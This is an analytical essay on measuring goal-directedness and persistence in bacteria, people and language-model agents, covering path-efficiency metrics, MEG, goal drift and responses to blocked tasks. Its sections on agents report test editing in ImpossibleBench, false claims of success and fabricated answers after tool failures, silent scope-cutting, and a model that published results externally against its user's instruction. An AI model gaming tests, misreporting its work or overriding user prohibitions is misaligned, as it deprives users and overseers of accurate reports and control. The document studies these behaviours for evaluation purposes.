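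### A bacterium and a person

Lee and McShea's first demonstration used another team's recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily from one end to the other. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, turns in a random direction after each one, and makes longer runs when the concentration is rising. They noted each cell's position along the channel every half second and counted a move as good if it ended at a higher concentration.

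They divided the channel into bands and found a *P* of about 0.04 in most of them. In one typical band, 14,510 of 27,803 moves were good, or about 52 per cent. *P* was about 0 at the end with the highest concentration and 0.16 at the other end. They attributed these end values to how they had selected the recordings. To measure path efficiency, they drew a goal line across the channel and measured the routes of the cells that reached it. *Q* was 0.714 for one goal line and 0.502 for another at a higher concentration.

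These figures for *P* and *Q* are hard to reconcile. If all moves were equally long, a cell that made 52 good moves and 48 bad ones would end up only 4 moves closer to the goal. Its average route would be about 25 times its starting distance, and *Q* would be about 0.04. The most likely reason for the much higher *Q* is that Lee and McShea could include only cells that reached the line during the recording, which would have left out most cells that wandered for a long time. They acknowledged that their sample favoured short routes but thought this would not bias the slope.

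This weakens their conclusion that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, which they support with the bacteria's low *P* and high *Q*. Their thought experiment supports it better. One person zigzags, gaining a little ground with nearly every step, which gives a high *P* and a very long route. Another mostly moves at random but occasionally heads straight for the goal, which gives a low *P* and a fairly efficient route. The two numbers can differ in this way only when some steps gain more ground than others.

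In the second demonstration, one person moved a finger over a metal plate to find a heat source hidden underneath. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 points about 2.5 centimetres apart. The person started at the centre and moved along the grid lines. The experimenters moved the source for each of the 40 runs. On average, the person first felt the heat from 3.92 grid units away.

*P* ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 units. It was about 0.4 or more within four units of the source and below 0.3 beyond that. *P* was above zero even where the person could feel nothing, partly because they could see the edges of the plate and turned toward areas they had not yet searched. The calculation of *R* allowed for the edges as barriers but not for the person seeing them in advance. Beyond 12 units there were too few moves to be informative, and one band's *P* of 1 was based on two moves.

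The slope for path efficiency was 5.673, so *Q* was 0.176. Part of this inefficiency comes from the measurement, because Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line but the route in steps along the grid. A source three points across and four points up is 5 units away in a straight line but 7 steps away on the grid, so someone who knew exactly where it was would still have scored less than 1.

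The person had a higher *P* than the bacteria and a lower *Q*, but Lee and McShea warn against comparing these values because the two tasks differed in nearly everything that mattered to the participants. They point out that a person immersed in the bacteria's channel would be concerned with drowning, not food. A meaningful comparison would need tasks that are alike in the respects relevant to both. The same caution applies to comparing AI agents that have different tools or work on different tasks.

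### An invented agent

Lee and McShea say that their measures apply to movement through any space of possible states, including the changing temperature of a house. In principle, the measures therefore apply to a language-model agent, whose actions change the state of a computer. For example, an agent might have to produce a sales report in a test environment with a fixed menu of commands. An experimenter could work out the smallest number of commands needed to finish from each state and use it as the distance to the goal.

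The agent takes 20 actions, and 14 of them bring the task closer to completion. A random choice from the menu would do so 30 per cent of the time, so *R* is 0.3 and

*P* = (14/20 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57

If the agent could type any command instead of choosing from a menu, almost no random command would help, so *R* would be close to 0. The same 20 actions would then give a *P* of about 0.7.

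To measure path efficiency, the experimenter sets three tasks whose shortest solutions take 4, 8 and 12 steps. The table compares this agent with another hypothetical agent.

| | 4-step task | 8-step task | 12-step task | *Q*, best-fitting line | *Q*, line through zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 6 steps | 14 steps | 22 steps | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Second agent | 14 steps | 18 steps | 22 steps | 1 | 0.48 |

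The first agent needs 16 more steps when the shortest solution grows by 8, so the slope is 2 and *Q* is 0.5. The second agent wastes ten steps on every task, however long it is. This fixed waste does not affect the slope of the best-fitting line, so the second agent gets a perfect score. Lee and McShea say to fit the line through zero, which lowers the second agent's score because of the waste and reverses the ranking of the two agents.

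### Detours, variety and the choice of goal

Workarounds often start with moves away from the goal, which lower *P*. Suppose the database rejects the agent's password halfway through an eight-step task. One agent stops there after four good moves, so its *P* is 1. Another goes back three steps, finds the figures elsewhere and finishes in seven more. Of its 14 moves, 11 were good, so its *P* is 0.69, and the agent that gave up scores higher for persistence. In James's examples, the air bubble likewise scores higher than the frog, because the bubble rises until it lodges under the jar and never makes a bad move, while the frog has to swim down to get out.

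The experimenter could avoid this result by recalculating the distances after the block. The shortest open route then begins with the three steps back, so they count as good moves. But the experimenter must then know every route that is still open. That may be possible in a small test environment, but on a real computer an agent may find a route that nobody had thought of. Lee and McShea also assume that conditions do not change much during a run, and a block violates this assumption.

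*Q* has a different weakness, since it depends on how direct an agent's routes are, not how many it has. An agent that always takes the same shortest route has a *Q* of 1, even if it would fail without that route, while an agent that knows four ways to finish but wastes some steps on each scores lower. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 used a mix of four ways to pass the tests while Claude Opus 4.1 mostly edited the tests, and *Q* would not reflect this difference. To measure variety, evaluators would have to block the routes one at a time and count how often the agent still finishes. The result would be closer to Sommerhoff's degree of directive correlation, which depends on the range of conditions a system can cope with.

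Both numbers also require the experimenter to choose a goal and a way of measuring distance beforehand. Editing a test, for example, is a good move toward passing the tests, but usually not toward meeting the specification. The same log therefore gives one *P* for each candidate goal, and the highest does not show which goal the agent had, because a short, easy goal that lies on the way to many others will often score well.

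### Goals that predict behaviour

An observer can ask how well a goal predicts what the system does, instead of choosing a distance. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG expresses a goal as a utility function, which gives a number to each possible outcome. The better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising this function, the more goal-directed it is toward that goal.

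Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of success the mouse could have, construct the behaviour that is as random as possible while still achieving that level. This covers clumsy mice as well as perfect ones, and assumes nothing else about them.
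2. Find which of these model behaviours best predicts what the mouse does.
3. Compare its predictions with those of someone who guesses at random.

For a single decision this gives

MEG = max E[log *p*(*D*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *D* is the action the mouse takes, *p*(*D*) is the probability of that action under the model behaviour, and *n* is the number of actions available. E is the average over what the mouse does, and max is the highest value across the model behaviours. For several decisions, the terms are added.

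Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model behaviour does the same, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess it is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0, because the cheese's location does not help to predict its movements. Sommerhoff's relation excludes the torpedo with the jammed rudder for the same reason.

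MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score does not depend on the scale of the utility function, and that a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. The researchers accept this result, but note that the score could be given a minus sign when behaviour does worse than chance. When the goal is unknown, they take the highest score across a class of utility functions.

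The experiments tested the measure on simulated agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew the agent toward the edge. The agent's score fell toward 0 as more of its moves were chosen at random. Even with the best possible behaviour, the score for reaching the target fell as the target grew from one square to as many as four, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed. This is a useful check on judgements about purpose, which often rest on success alone. However, the experiments were small and did not involve language models.

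MEG works for behaviour that involves detours, since good behaviour in a maze includes going round walls, but its score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the observer counts a system's own actions as outcomes, any fixed pattern of behaviour can receive the highest score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

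### Performance compared with ability

An agent may also score poorly because it lacks the skill to do better, as Ehring's bird of prey failed to kill what it hunted. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate skill from effort. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula compares three average results on a task:

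GD = (*A* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*)

*A* is the result the model achieves, *B* is the result of choosing at random, and *C* is the result the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. (Their own notation uses *R* for results, which would clash with Lee and McShea's *R*.) Like *P*, the score is 0 for chance and 1 for the best that the measure allows, but here the best depends on the model. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random building gives 15 centimetres, and the model's towers average 16. If it could have managed 17, its score is 0.5. A less able model that could have managed only 16.5 would score 0.67 with the same towers.

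Everitt and colleagues estimated *C* by testing each skill separately in a simulated world of blocks 5 to 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of around 10 per cent. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers first asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it believed were tallest. The average height of its towers was *C*.

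The other three tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the first, the model knew the heights and only had to name the best division. In the second it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In the third it had to measure the blocks as well. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly 30 times per setting, in March and April 2025.

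Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and it was not certain that they fell short. A common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro took a single reading of each block, remarked that it should probably take more, and went ahead without them. No model built the two towers perfectly when the environment interfered, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very highly on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed.

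The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether long conversations degraded the models' work. The Gemini models generally did better when led through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, so length alone cannot explain the shortfall.

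Another test is closer to persistence as Nagel described it. The model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower falls when it reaches a certain height, and the model can then give up or start again. Willingness to rebuild followed the same order as the main scores, except among the Gemini models. Unlike *P*, this test includes a real perturbation and counts giving up as a lack of persistence. But it cannot easily distinguish a model that is trying again from one that is repeating itself. Everitt and colleagues raised this problem about a similar test, which counted how many readings a model took before it stopped. In that test, some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and kept measuring the same block.

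The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it makes too little effort on both, *C* will be too low and its score too high. The score also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that training may have given models other aims, such as keeping their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be careless about the tower, or it may be effectively pursuing a short answer.

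A later experiment shows how an unstated attraction can affect an agent's route. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small mazes and compared its steps with the best possible ones. Mirroring or rotating a maze made no significant difference. But when the maze contained a key with no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the exit and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. Taking that path adds no steps, so neither *P* nor *Q* would reveal the attraction. An observer would have to consider that the key might be a goal or, as Arghal and colleagues did, compare the run with one in the same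 maze without a key.

Some disturbances are attempts to change a system's goal. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a test that includes such attempts. A system scores higher if it keeps returning to its objective and lower if it adopts whichever goal it was given last. This scoring makes sense if an attacker is trying to divert an agent from its user's request. But if the user changes their mind, the new instruction resets the goal, much as turning a thermostat's dial does, and following it shows no lack of persistence. The tester has to decide which instructions are disturbances and which set the goal.

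### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

All of these measures depend on the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Most of their examples are about MEG.

In the first example, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so aimless wandering cannot be distinguished from pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that any agent would count as goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, but they reply that 0 is also the highest score any mouse in that grid can get, so every behaviour is as goal-directed as it can be.

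In the second example, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so random behaviour again matches the best possible behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that MacDermott and colleagues' result about outcomes a system cannot affect may deal with the stone, but they think a third example is harder. In this one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse's choices affect the outcome depends on how the observer describes the outcome. The method of Everitt and colleagues gives no score to the stone or to the mouse near the black hole, because *A*, *B* and *C* are all equal and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method could handle such cases by taking the agent's limited abilities into account.

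It seems right that the stone has no score, and a score of 0 is reasonable for the mouse without cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. On this reading, a score of 0 means that the grid provides no evidence about the mouse's goals, even if no mouse could have scored higher there. The mouse may still be searching for cheese. To find out, an experimenter would have to put cheese in the grid on some occasions and not on others.

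Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. The mouse's goal could be to eat this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. It could be to eat the cheese now or to secure it for later. More generally, they ask how an observer can tell a goal with certain conditions from one with the same conditions and one more. They think this is very hard without precise definitions of the goals, and they doubt that such definitions would be practical outside toy examples.

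They also point out that MEG treats the agent as acting alone. If two mice compete for the cheese and each reacts to what it expects the other to do, the calculation has to include their reasoning about each other. Methods for this exist, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so the objection is a practical one.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score reflects a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it, not an underlying property of the system. They accept that such scores may still be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions.

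The best reply is that the scores are relative, but that this does not make them subjective. A train's speed relative to the track differs from its speed relative to a passenger walking along the aisle, but once someone has chosen the reference point, instruments can measure its speed. Similarly, once an observer has specified the goal, the variables and the environment, a mouse's score does not depend on the observer's opinion, and it may be 0. Experiments can also address many questions about how to describe the goal. An experimenter can replace the cheese with bread to see whether any food will do, or lock it in a box until evening to see whether the mouse waits. Experiments cannot distinguish between two descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every situation the experimenter can create, but the score for each is still a fact about the mouse.

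The reply does not justify using a single number for how goal-directed a system is, regardless of its goal and surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard are right to reject such a number, and Lee and McShea would agree, since they expect their values to change with the setting. The ranking that Everitt and colleagues found across four tasks is evidence of something more general, but all four tasks involved stacking blocks, and they say that establishing it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

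Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to simulate several agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops, examining features such as persistence without first defining a goal. Simulations could reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. But persistence is always toward some goal, so an observer who sees an agent return repeatedly to the same server must say what it is trying to get there before calling it persistent, and must then decide how specifically to describe that goal.

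## What language-model agents do when a task is blocked

An agent may keep returning to the same server because it needs something that the server supplies. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a sales program running on a new computer. The program draws its charts with a package, a bundle of ready-made code that the agent has to download, and the server that supplies the package is down. The agent could

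- try the download again,
- use a copy of the package that is already on the disk,
- write its own code to draw the charts,
- delete the charts from the program, or
- stop and report the problem to the user.

### Which end stays fixed

The first four responses can all leave the user with a program that starts, but only a successful retry or the copy gives the user the program as its developers wrote it. An agent that deletes the charts has kept the goal of producing a program that starts but given up the goal of producing one that draws charts, if it ever had that second goal.

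An experimenter could find out which goal the agent had by bringing the server back while the agent is still working, and telling the agent. If it was trying to recover the original program, it should now download the package and restore the charts, but if it only wanted a program that starts, it has no reason to.

Some agents respond to a blocked task by writing substitutes or cutting features. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, sorts more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong. Some agents invented missing information. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a database column for economic resilience, although there was no such column according to the background information. Other agents redefined the goal at the start without recognising that they had done so, or cut the scope of the task to produce something that looked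 valid. Since the collection contains only failures, it doesn't show how often agents respond to obstacles in these ways. The paper also describes the cuts in scope as deliberate, which is hard to establish from a log, because an agent that thought the missing part was optional would leave much the same record.

Barandiaran and Rama count coherent abandonment as one way purposive behaviour can properly end, so reporting the problem can be purposive even though it looks like giving up. The user may also be able to get the package in a minute. A report also fits a wider goal, such as doing what the user would want. An observer can apply the outward criteria to that goal too, but only after working out what the user would want in each situation.

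### Whether the response depends on the obstacle

The negative-feedback account requires the result of one step to control the next. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that applies cybernetics to agents, uses the term "feedback blindness" for a model's tendency to repeat its earlier plan without taking account of what a tool returned. A repeated download could be an example, but it could also be a sensible response to a short outage. An experimenter could find out which by changing only the error message. An agent that responds to its results should retry if told that the server is temporarily unavailable, and stop retrying if told that the package no longer exists.

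Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) varied the failure in a similar way in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of an invented bank account. They forced it to call the tool, which always failed in one of eight ways. In two, the tool returned an error. In the other six, it reported success but returned nothing usable, such as a garbled value or the word "redacted" in place of the number. Retrying could not help, because every call returned the same thing.

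How often the model answered dishonestly depended heavily on how the tool failed. Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's result did not support, or blamed a rule or limitation that did not exist. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, none of its answers were dishonest after the tool returned an error, but 45.3 per cent were when the tool reported success and redacted the value. For the other silent failures, the rate ranged from 3.5 per cent, when the result broke off before the value, to 23.3 per cent, when the value was garbled. Each rate is based on 86 questions.

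So the model responded to feedback, but much more reliably when the feedback explicitly indicated a failure. If the package server sent an empty file and reported a successful download, an agent like this might carry on as though it had the package. It might not have noticed the failure, so this would not show that it was trying to appear successful.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, ruled out that explanation by making every failure visible. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because a file was missing or the agent lacked permission, and collected 3,600 responses from six models. With ordinary instructions, 22.8 per cent of the responses falsely claimed success. Sethi and colleagues found a rate of zero for explicit errors, but most of the false claims in this study came from certain tasks. In the first three models tested,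 the rate was close to zero without pressure from the user and reached 85 per cent when the user insisted on one of a fixed set of answers. False claims were also common when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. Each kind of pressure was used with different tasks, so the user's wording may not be the only cause of these differences.

These false claims are poor evidence that the models had a persistent goal of giving the user an answer, because changes to the instructions mostly removed them. When Zhu and colleagues required a report with separate entries for status, evidence, limitations and next action, false claims of success fell to 0.8 per cent, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9 to 98.8 per cent. Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest answers from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent by adding one sentence that required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded. GPT-5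 and o3 changed in much the same way in ImpossibleBench when the instructions gave them a way out of the task. The tendency looks more like a default way of finishing when nobody has said what to do about a failure.

### The independence of obstacle and response

Agents easily meet Nagel's requirement of independence. An agent can delete the charts while the server is working, and can leave them alone while it is down. The error message and whatever the model does with it connect the outage to the response, but Nagel discounted connections that the system itself provides. The silent failures in Sethi and colleagues' experiment are like cutting a thermostat's wire, since the failure remains but the signal that would have changed the response is gone.

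An exception can occur when the agent reaches its model over the same network as the package server. A network fault could then block the download and stop the agent at the same moment, and an observer might wrongly think the agent had given up.

We generally learn very little about an agent from the fact that it meets Nagel's independence condition, because almost any computer program does. A ten-line script that tries a download three times and then looks for a copy on the disk meets it. Nagel introduced the condition to exclude things like a ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl.

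### Whether each response fits its obstacle

Sommerhoff's relation is harder to satisfy, because each response has to succeed against its own obstacle and fail against the others. The table shows what four responses would achieve against three obstacles. The disk holds a copy of the package only in the second row.

| Obstacle | Wait and retry | Use the copy | Correct the name | Delete the charts |
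|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server down for a minute | Charts work | Fails | Fails | Starts without charts |
| Server down all day | Fails | Charts work | Fails | Starts without charts |
| Agent misspelled the package's name | Fails | Fails | Charts work | Starts without charts |

An agent limited to these responses has to choose a different one in each of the three cases to get the charts working. If it does, its responses are directively correlated with the obstacles. An agent that always deletes the charts gets the program to start in all three cases with one response. Its behaviour is plastic with respect to a program that starts under Braithwaite's definition, because the same end follows in several circumstances, but not under Sommerhoff's, because nothing the agent does has to match the obstacle. The agent resembles the clock that is right at noon in a warm or cold room because temperature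 hardly affects it.

The same is true of an agent that always writes its own charting code. Its success in solving the user's problem shows only that writing a substitute works against many obstacles, not that the agent can tell one obstacle from another.

The table also illustrates W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics that Wang and colleagues apply to agents. Roughly, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. An agent that can only retry and look for copies will fail in the case in the third row, however long it works.

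### Blocking some routes and leaving others open

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to filling in such a table with real agents. It has 327 tasks that require information from a fictional shop's records. To solve one, an agent must search a collection of 1,665 tools and use at least five of them in sequence. The researchers blocked some of the tools that solutions relied on, always leaving at least one route open. They replaced each blocked tool with one that returned an error, returned nonsense (such as "tuna" for the status of a refund), or did something similar but not identical.

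GPT-5.4 solved 51.90 per cent of the tasks when nothing was blocked, about 30 per cent when only one route remained, and 11.36 per cent when that route was the longest. Three other models also did worse as Liu and colleagues closed more routes. In one comparison, they kept the same tools blocked and changed only how the replacements behaved. Every model they compared did worst when the replacements silently returned nonsense, which agrees with what Sethi and colleagues found about unsignalled failures.

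These agents therefore have some plasticity, since they sometimes reach the same answer after their options have narrowed. But the success rates don't show exactly how much. An agent that would have taken the remaining route anyway has not changed its means because of the obstacle, so the experimenters would need to compare its routes on the same task with and without the block. The longest route is also harder regardless of the block, because accuracy generally fell as the shortest solution got longer, even when every tool worked. A fairer comparison would use an unblocked task that takes as many steps as the route left open.

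An agent that keeps working on a blocked task does not necessarily find or use another way to do it. Liu and colleagues told agents that had stopped with a wrong answer to keep exploring, up to five times, and most improved by less than 5 percentage points. In failed runs with blocked tools, 71.1 per cent of unhelpful calls came after the agent had found a tool that would have helped.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, tested recovery within a single line of code. They gave models small programming tasks, such as counting the words that start with a vowel, and wrote the first few characters of the answer, which the model had to continue. Some beginnings were helpful, some were harmless, like "0 +", and some led toward the wrong calculation but could still be rescued, for example by multiplying the wrong beginning by zero and then adding the right calculation.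 Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, completed the task about 97 per cent of the time after a helpful beginning, 63 per cent after a harmless one and 15 per cent after a misleading one. Six other models showed the same pattern, succeeding between 8 and 21 per cent of the time after misleading beginnings.

This is a clean test of persistence, because the task stays the same while the obstacle gets harder. However, the models could not reason first or delete the bad beginning, as an agent working on a real program could. Sen Sharma and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often resumed the task on the next line, but did not analyse this. The low scores show that these models rarely compensate for a false start in the middle of a line, but that is little evidence of how an agent would deal with a missing package.

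### Keeping to a goal over a long run

An agent can also lose its goal without meeting an obstacle. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions might tell an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while emails and news stories pressed it to pursue profit. One of their drift scores subtracts the share of available money that the agent put into the right stocks from the share in an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

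When the instructions stated the goal emphatically, pressure alone caused little drift. Agents drifted more when they had to pursue profit first and return to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 of these runs, even after 64 rounds, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell those it already held.

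Arike and colleagues suggested that agents tend to repeat their earlier patterns of action. When they replaced an agent's earlier messages with random text, the models drifted more as the random text grew longer, but filling the same space with one repeated word had much less effect. They called this evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, steady behaviour under pressure is weaker evidence of a persistent goal than it looks. An agent that repeats its earlier actions will stay on course as long as the goal keeps requiring the same action, so the test is whether it still pursues the goal when that requires a different one.

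These were models from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Their score measures the agent's position at each round, so an agent that corrects the fund can return to zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, usually continued in the wrong direction. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering generally recognised the right goal but pursued it poorly.

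Taking over a badly run fund is a good test of persistence, because the agent starts off course and has to get back. In the package example, a second agent that took over after the first had deleted the charts would inherit the first agent's drift if it only kept the reduced program running. The results suggest that recovery depends on the model, and Menon and colleagues found in a simulated emergency room that it also depends on the setting. They ran each condition ten times in the stock simulation but only five in the emergency room, so the finding about setting is preliminary.

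### Developers' reports of workarounds

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas a new model trained for long tasks often kept trying. In one case, the new model published results outside the company even though its user had told it not to. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and later restored limited access.

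Cases like this are worrying, but a single striking workaround is weak evidence that an agent meets the criteria. Sommerhoff's relation concerns how the agent would have responded to other obstacles, and one run shows its response to only one. Companies also select the cases they publish. Suppose an agent is blocked in 10,000 runs and finds a surprising workaround in ten of them. Those ten cases are more than enough for a report. An agent that found a surprising workaround in half of its runs would produce 5,000 cases, but a report with three examples would look the same for both agents.

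OpenAI's comparison with its earlier models is more informative than the case itself, because the earlier models met similar restrictions and gave up. To test its new safeguards, the company also replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, and noted that the model might not do the same thing each time. To find the missing rates, developers could replay each blocked session a hundred times without the new safeguards, changing the obstacle in some replays. They could then report how often the model found another route and whether the route depended on the obstacle.

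### Forbidden means

Suppose the user has also told the agent to install software only from the company's approved server, and the copy on the disk came from somewhere else. One agent uses the copy anyway. A second rejects it and writes its own charting code or, if it can't, stops and reports the problem. A third stops whenever a download fails, whatever the user has said about copies.

If the goal is a program that draws charts, the first agent looks the most persistent. None of the criteria depends on whether anyone permitted the means. A torpedo that crosses neutral waters to reach its target is no less persistent for doing so. This is a limitation when judging an agent's conduct, but it is easy to fix by treating the prohibition on installing anything from an unapproved source as a second goal.

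Keeping the prohibition is an end the agent already meets and has to maintain, unlike getting a program to run, so it fits the conditions Nagel set out in 1961. The server outage is the disturbance, because it makes using the copy the easiest way to finish the task. The second agent compensates by taking a different route or stopping. If an agent leaves the copy alone while the server is working, that is weak evidence that it will keep the prohibition, since it has no reason to use the copy. Only runs in which the prohibition makes the task harder are good evidence.

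If writing a substitute is too difficult, the second and third agents will both stop and may look the same. The experimenter can tell them apart by lifting the prohibition, since the second agent should then use the copy and the third will still stop. The experimenter can also ban substitutes instead of copies, and the second agent should change its method again. If its behaviour follows the prohibition in this way, avoiding forbidden means is one of its ends by the same standard that getting the program running is.

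The first agent may have broken the rule because it gave the program priority, misunderstood the rule, or lost track of it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer. To test for forgetting, an experimenter could repeat the rule just before the download fails. If the agent then leaves the copy alone, forgetting is a more likely explanation than a preference for the program.

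Evidence about one prohibition may not carry over to another. In ImpossibleBench, strict instructions nearly stopped GPT-5 from forcing contradictory tests to pass on short problems, but had much less effect on large software projects. Menon and colleagues also gave models one goal in the system's instructions and an openly contradictory one from the user. A model's tendency to follow the system's instructions did not reliably predict whether it would resist drift. Qwen3-235B, for example, ranked third in following them but was among the models that adopted GPT-4o mini's drift.

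### Verdicts on the criteria

The table applies the criteria to language-model agents as a group, although results differ between models. In the last row, a prohibition counts as a goal in its own right.

| Criterion | Evidence needed | Evidence that exists | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Changing the result of one step changes the next step in a way that brings the goal closer | Sethi and colleagues found honest reports after explicit errors, but up to 45.3 per cent dishonest answers after silent failures | Partly met. Models respond to explicit errors, but the studies say less about whether the response brings the goal closer |
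| Plasticity | The agent reaches the same end when its usual route is closed | In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's success fell from 51.90 per cent to about 30 with one route left, and to 11.36 if that was the longest | Probably met, over a limited range |
| Directive correlation | Each response suits its own obstacle and would fail against others | Liu and colleagues varied the obstacles but mainly reported success rates, not which response met which obstacle | Not established |
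| Persistence | The agent returns to its course after repeated disturbances | Sen Sharma and colleagues found little recovery from misleading starts; Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recovered from inherited drift and several models did not | Met by some models in some settings |
| Independence | The obstacle can occur without the response, and the response without the obstacle | In Sethi and colleagues' silent failures, the obstacle often occurred without an honest report | Met, as it is by almost any program |
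| Keeping a prohibition | The agent avoids the forbidden route when it is the easiest, and uses it once someone lifts the ban | OpenAI describes selected cases without rates; in ImpossibleBench, the effect of strict instructions differed between sets of tasks | Varies with the setting, with no general rate |

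## Whether the goal belongs to the model, its scaffold or the whole loop

An agent that downloads a package on its fourth attempt may have succeeded because its model kept asking to try again, or because its scaffold automatically repeats every failed command. The two logs may look much the same. A claim that an agent is persistent is therefore incomplete until we know which system it refers to. There are at least three candidates:

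- The trained model is a function from text to text. Its parameters do not change while people use it, and it keeps no record of one call when it answers the next.
- The run is the model together with the text that builds up during one task, which includes the request, the model's earlier output and the results of its commands.
- The whole loop also includes the scaffold, and the files and servers on which the commands act.

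### Tracing the error signal

Suppose again that a user wants a sales program to work, and the server that supplies its charting package is down.

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of tools.
2. The model returns text that contains a download command.
3. The scaffold runs the command, and the server does not answer.
4. The scaffold adds an error message to the text and sends all of it to the model.
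5. The model returns a command to search the disk for a copy.

The obstacle is in the surroundings, at step 3. In cybernetics, an error is the remaining distance from the goal, so the message at step 4 is not an error until something compares it with the user's request. A silent server is a problem only because the user wants charts. The model makes the comparison at step 5, which it can do only because the scaffold has sent it both the message and the request.

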